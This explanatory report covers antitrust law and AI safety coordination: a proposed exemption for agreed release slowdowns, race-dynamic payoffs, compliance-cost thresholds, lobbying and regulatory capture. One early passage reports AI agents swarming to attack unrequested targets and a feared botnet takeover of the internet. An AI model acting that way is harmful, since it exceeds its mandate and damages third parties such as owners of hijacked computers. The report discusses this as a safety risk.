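Even a weak case can worry a company because the damages can be large. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $120 million. American law triples that to $360 million, and any one defendant could have to pay all of it. A broad exemption would remove this risk for agreements on release dates, limits on capability or the amount of compute in a training run. Depending on its wording, it might also protect companies that used safety meetings to discuss prices.

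### The safety case for acting together

Amodei gives two reasons for a slowdown. First, AI now contributes so much to AI research that progress could exceed developers' ability to understand and control their models. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

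A developer that waits alone may simply lose customers. The following invented figures show one developer's profit, after subtracting its average losses from accidents:

| | Rival releases quickly | Rival takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer releases quickly** | $7 billion | $11.5 billion |
| **Developer takes longer** | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |

Each developer earns more by releasing quickly, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and make $7 billion, although both would make $9 billion if they waited. A binding agreement would solve the problem, and Amodei says coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

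Members of a price-fixing cartel face the same choices, with "cut prices" in place of "release quickly". An enforcer could not tell from the developers' profits whether they gain from fewer accidents, which would also benefit customers, or from weaker competition, which would harm customers. The enforcer would need evidence about the risks themselves.

Europe's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces AI risk, according to the headline of a Law360 report. It can do so if customers avoid a developer after a serious accident, because developers then have a commercial reason to be careful. Competition does less to prevent harm to people who are not customers, such as the owners of hijacked computers.

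### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them.

The financial benefit could be large. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and a developer replaces it every four months, it spends $30 billion a year. If all the leading developers agreed to wait six months between models, each would spend $20 billion, saving $10 billion a year even before weaker competition let them raise prices. Amodei wants developers to use the extra time for safety research, which would reduce the savings, but an exemption alone wouldn't require them to do so.

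But a slowdown would protect the leaders only if their followers slowed down too. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and halve their pace for eight months. They make four months of progress while a Chinese developer that keeps its old pace makes eight, so the lead disappears. The Chinese developer might slow down as well, because it would have less to learn from the leaders. Chip controls could also hold it back. Without either effect, the American companies would lose the premium they charge for being ahead.

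A slowdown could also make a single dominant developer less likely, since it would restrain whichever company was benefiting most from AI-assisted research. The more likely danger is that three or four companies settle into a stable group and stop trying hard to overtake one another. In March a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, said concentration was not a problem because there were "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept leapfrogging each other (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). An agreement among the four defendants in the *Buist* case would undermine that argument even if all of them stayed in business.

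### Narrower ways to cooperate

The developers could do much of the safety work without agreeing on output or prices. They could warn each other about a dangerous flaw, develop common tests or let the same outside evaluators inspect their models. None of this requires a company to tell its rivals when it plans to release a model. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

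The main options differ in who makes the decision and in how much legal protection they give.

| Arrangement | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the FTC and Justice Department | Explain which kinds of cooperation they would judge under the rule of reason | Does not bind courts |
| Business review letter | State whether the Justice Department intends to challenge one proposed project | Does not stop private lawsuits |
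| Joint research venture registered under a 1984 law | Ensure review under the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss | Does not cover agreements on prices or output |
| Law requiring safety tests | Impose the same duty on every covered developer, with no agreement between rivals | Congress has to pass it |

The agencies partly caused this uncertainty. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and from February to April 2026 they collected comments on possible replacements. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) responded to that request. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). An article in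 Lawfare recommends that the agencies restore and update the guidance so that companies know good-faith safety research is not in itself illegal.

Almost none of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One objected even to agencies weighing safety against lost competition, because of the *Professional Engineers* decision. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count, so they are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view was.

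A law requiring safety tests would avoid the antitrust problem most completely. Developers might still release models more slowly, but each would be obeying the law instead of following an agreement with its rivals. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed a law that would require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and let the government block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks.

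### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Rules can also favour large companies. If testing, legal advice and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, and a company with $50 million spends 20 percent. Compliance is a fixed cost, so it adds to economies of scale, as training does.

At the frontier, however, a $10 million compliance bill hardly matters. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in half a year on compute for research and other uses besides serving customers. The bill is more serious for smaller developers further behind. Mistral's main training run for Large 4 used an estimated $23 million of chip time, so a $10 million bill would add more than 40 percent to that. A uniform rule would therefore most hurt the small developers whose models help keep the leaders' prices down.

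Lawmakers can reverse this with a size threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from that duty. (Smaller developers that train very large models still have some others, such as reporting serious incidents.) In a statement on American leadership in AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. If the duty cost $10 million a year, the burden would fall as follows:

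| Yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 percent of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 2 percent | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| $10 billion | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |

A threshold gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. A company that keeps 85 cents of each extra dollar would be worse off after crossing the threshold until its revenue reached about $512 million. A fast-growing AI company would pass through that range quickly, so the distortion is small.

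Lawmakers can also set a threshold by computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, whatever the company's revenue. Anthropic's June proposal used the same number but would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending condition covers newcomers with few customers and a great deal of investors' money. For a company with $50 million in revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget, $10 million is 20 percent of revenue but less than 1 percent of the budget, so the share of revenue greatly exaggerates its burden.

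Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that neither the accord nor current bills adjust their requirements to company size. This does not matter yet for the accord, since its only signatories are six very large companies, but it would if Congress made the same controls law for every company. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety rules without shielding the leading companies from competition.

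### Lobbying and election money

In quarterly disclosures to Congress, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so much of Meta's spending probably had nothing to do with AI models. Anthropic's total was less than 0.1 percent of its $4.59 billion in revenue that year.

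Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set aside $65 million to help candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

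The companies are often on opposite sides:

| Dispute | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 | Elon Musk, who owned xAI | OpenAI and Meta |
| Federal limits on state AI laws | Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and, in 2025, OpenAI | Anthropic, unless federal standards come first |
| Sales of advanced chips to China | Nvidia | Anthropic |

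Anthropic first opposed SB 1047 and later gave it hedged support. The AI Now Institute recounts that Amodei told the governor the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a proposed ban on state AI regulation in Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. Anthropic still opposed such a ban in June 2026, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

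Each company's position usually fits its business. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Anthropic would face less foreign competition if Nvidia couldn't. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would rather not comply with 50 sets of state rules. Anthropic's support for costly safety rules on companies of its own size is harder to explain by immediate profit, although such rules would also make its rivals adopt practices it already follows. This pattern makes the September 2026 agreement among the leading developers' executives unusual and gives antitrust officials a reason to examine it closely.

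### When influence becomes capture

In August the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei thought the risk of regulatory capture depended on a regulation's content, and said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down.

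Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define regulatory capture as an industry repeatedly and deliberately turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Successful lobbying alone doesn't prove capture. A researcher also has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and connect the change to the industry's efforts.

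By that definition, the exemption request was an attempt at influence that had failed by early December. Anthropic successfully influenced SB 53 by helping to shape its threshold, but the result spares small competitors and imposes costs on Anthropic. The veto of SB 1047 is a better candidate for capture, because several large developers opposed the bill and got what they wanted. Proving capture would still require showing that the bill served the public and that their lobbying caused the veto. Some critics without a financial stake also opposed the bill.

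Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for a 2024 study of regulatory capture in AI. Whereas Ferguson worries about rules that keep newcomers out, the specialists were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals. Fifteen said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials think about, and 13 named direct advocacy.

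Companies can also capture the people who enforce a rule after it is in place. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic could stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees around them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the backers. Bank supervisors also work inside the banks they inspect, but the government requires their presence and can impose fines. The accord's auditors will have no such power behind them unless Congress provides it.
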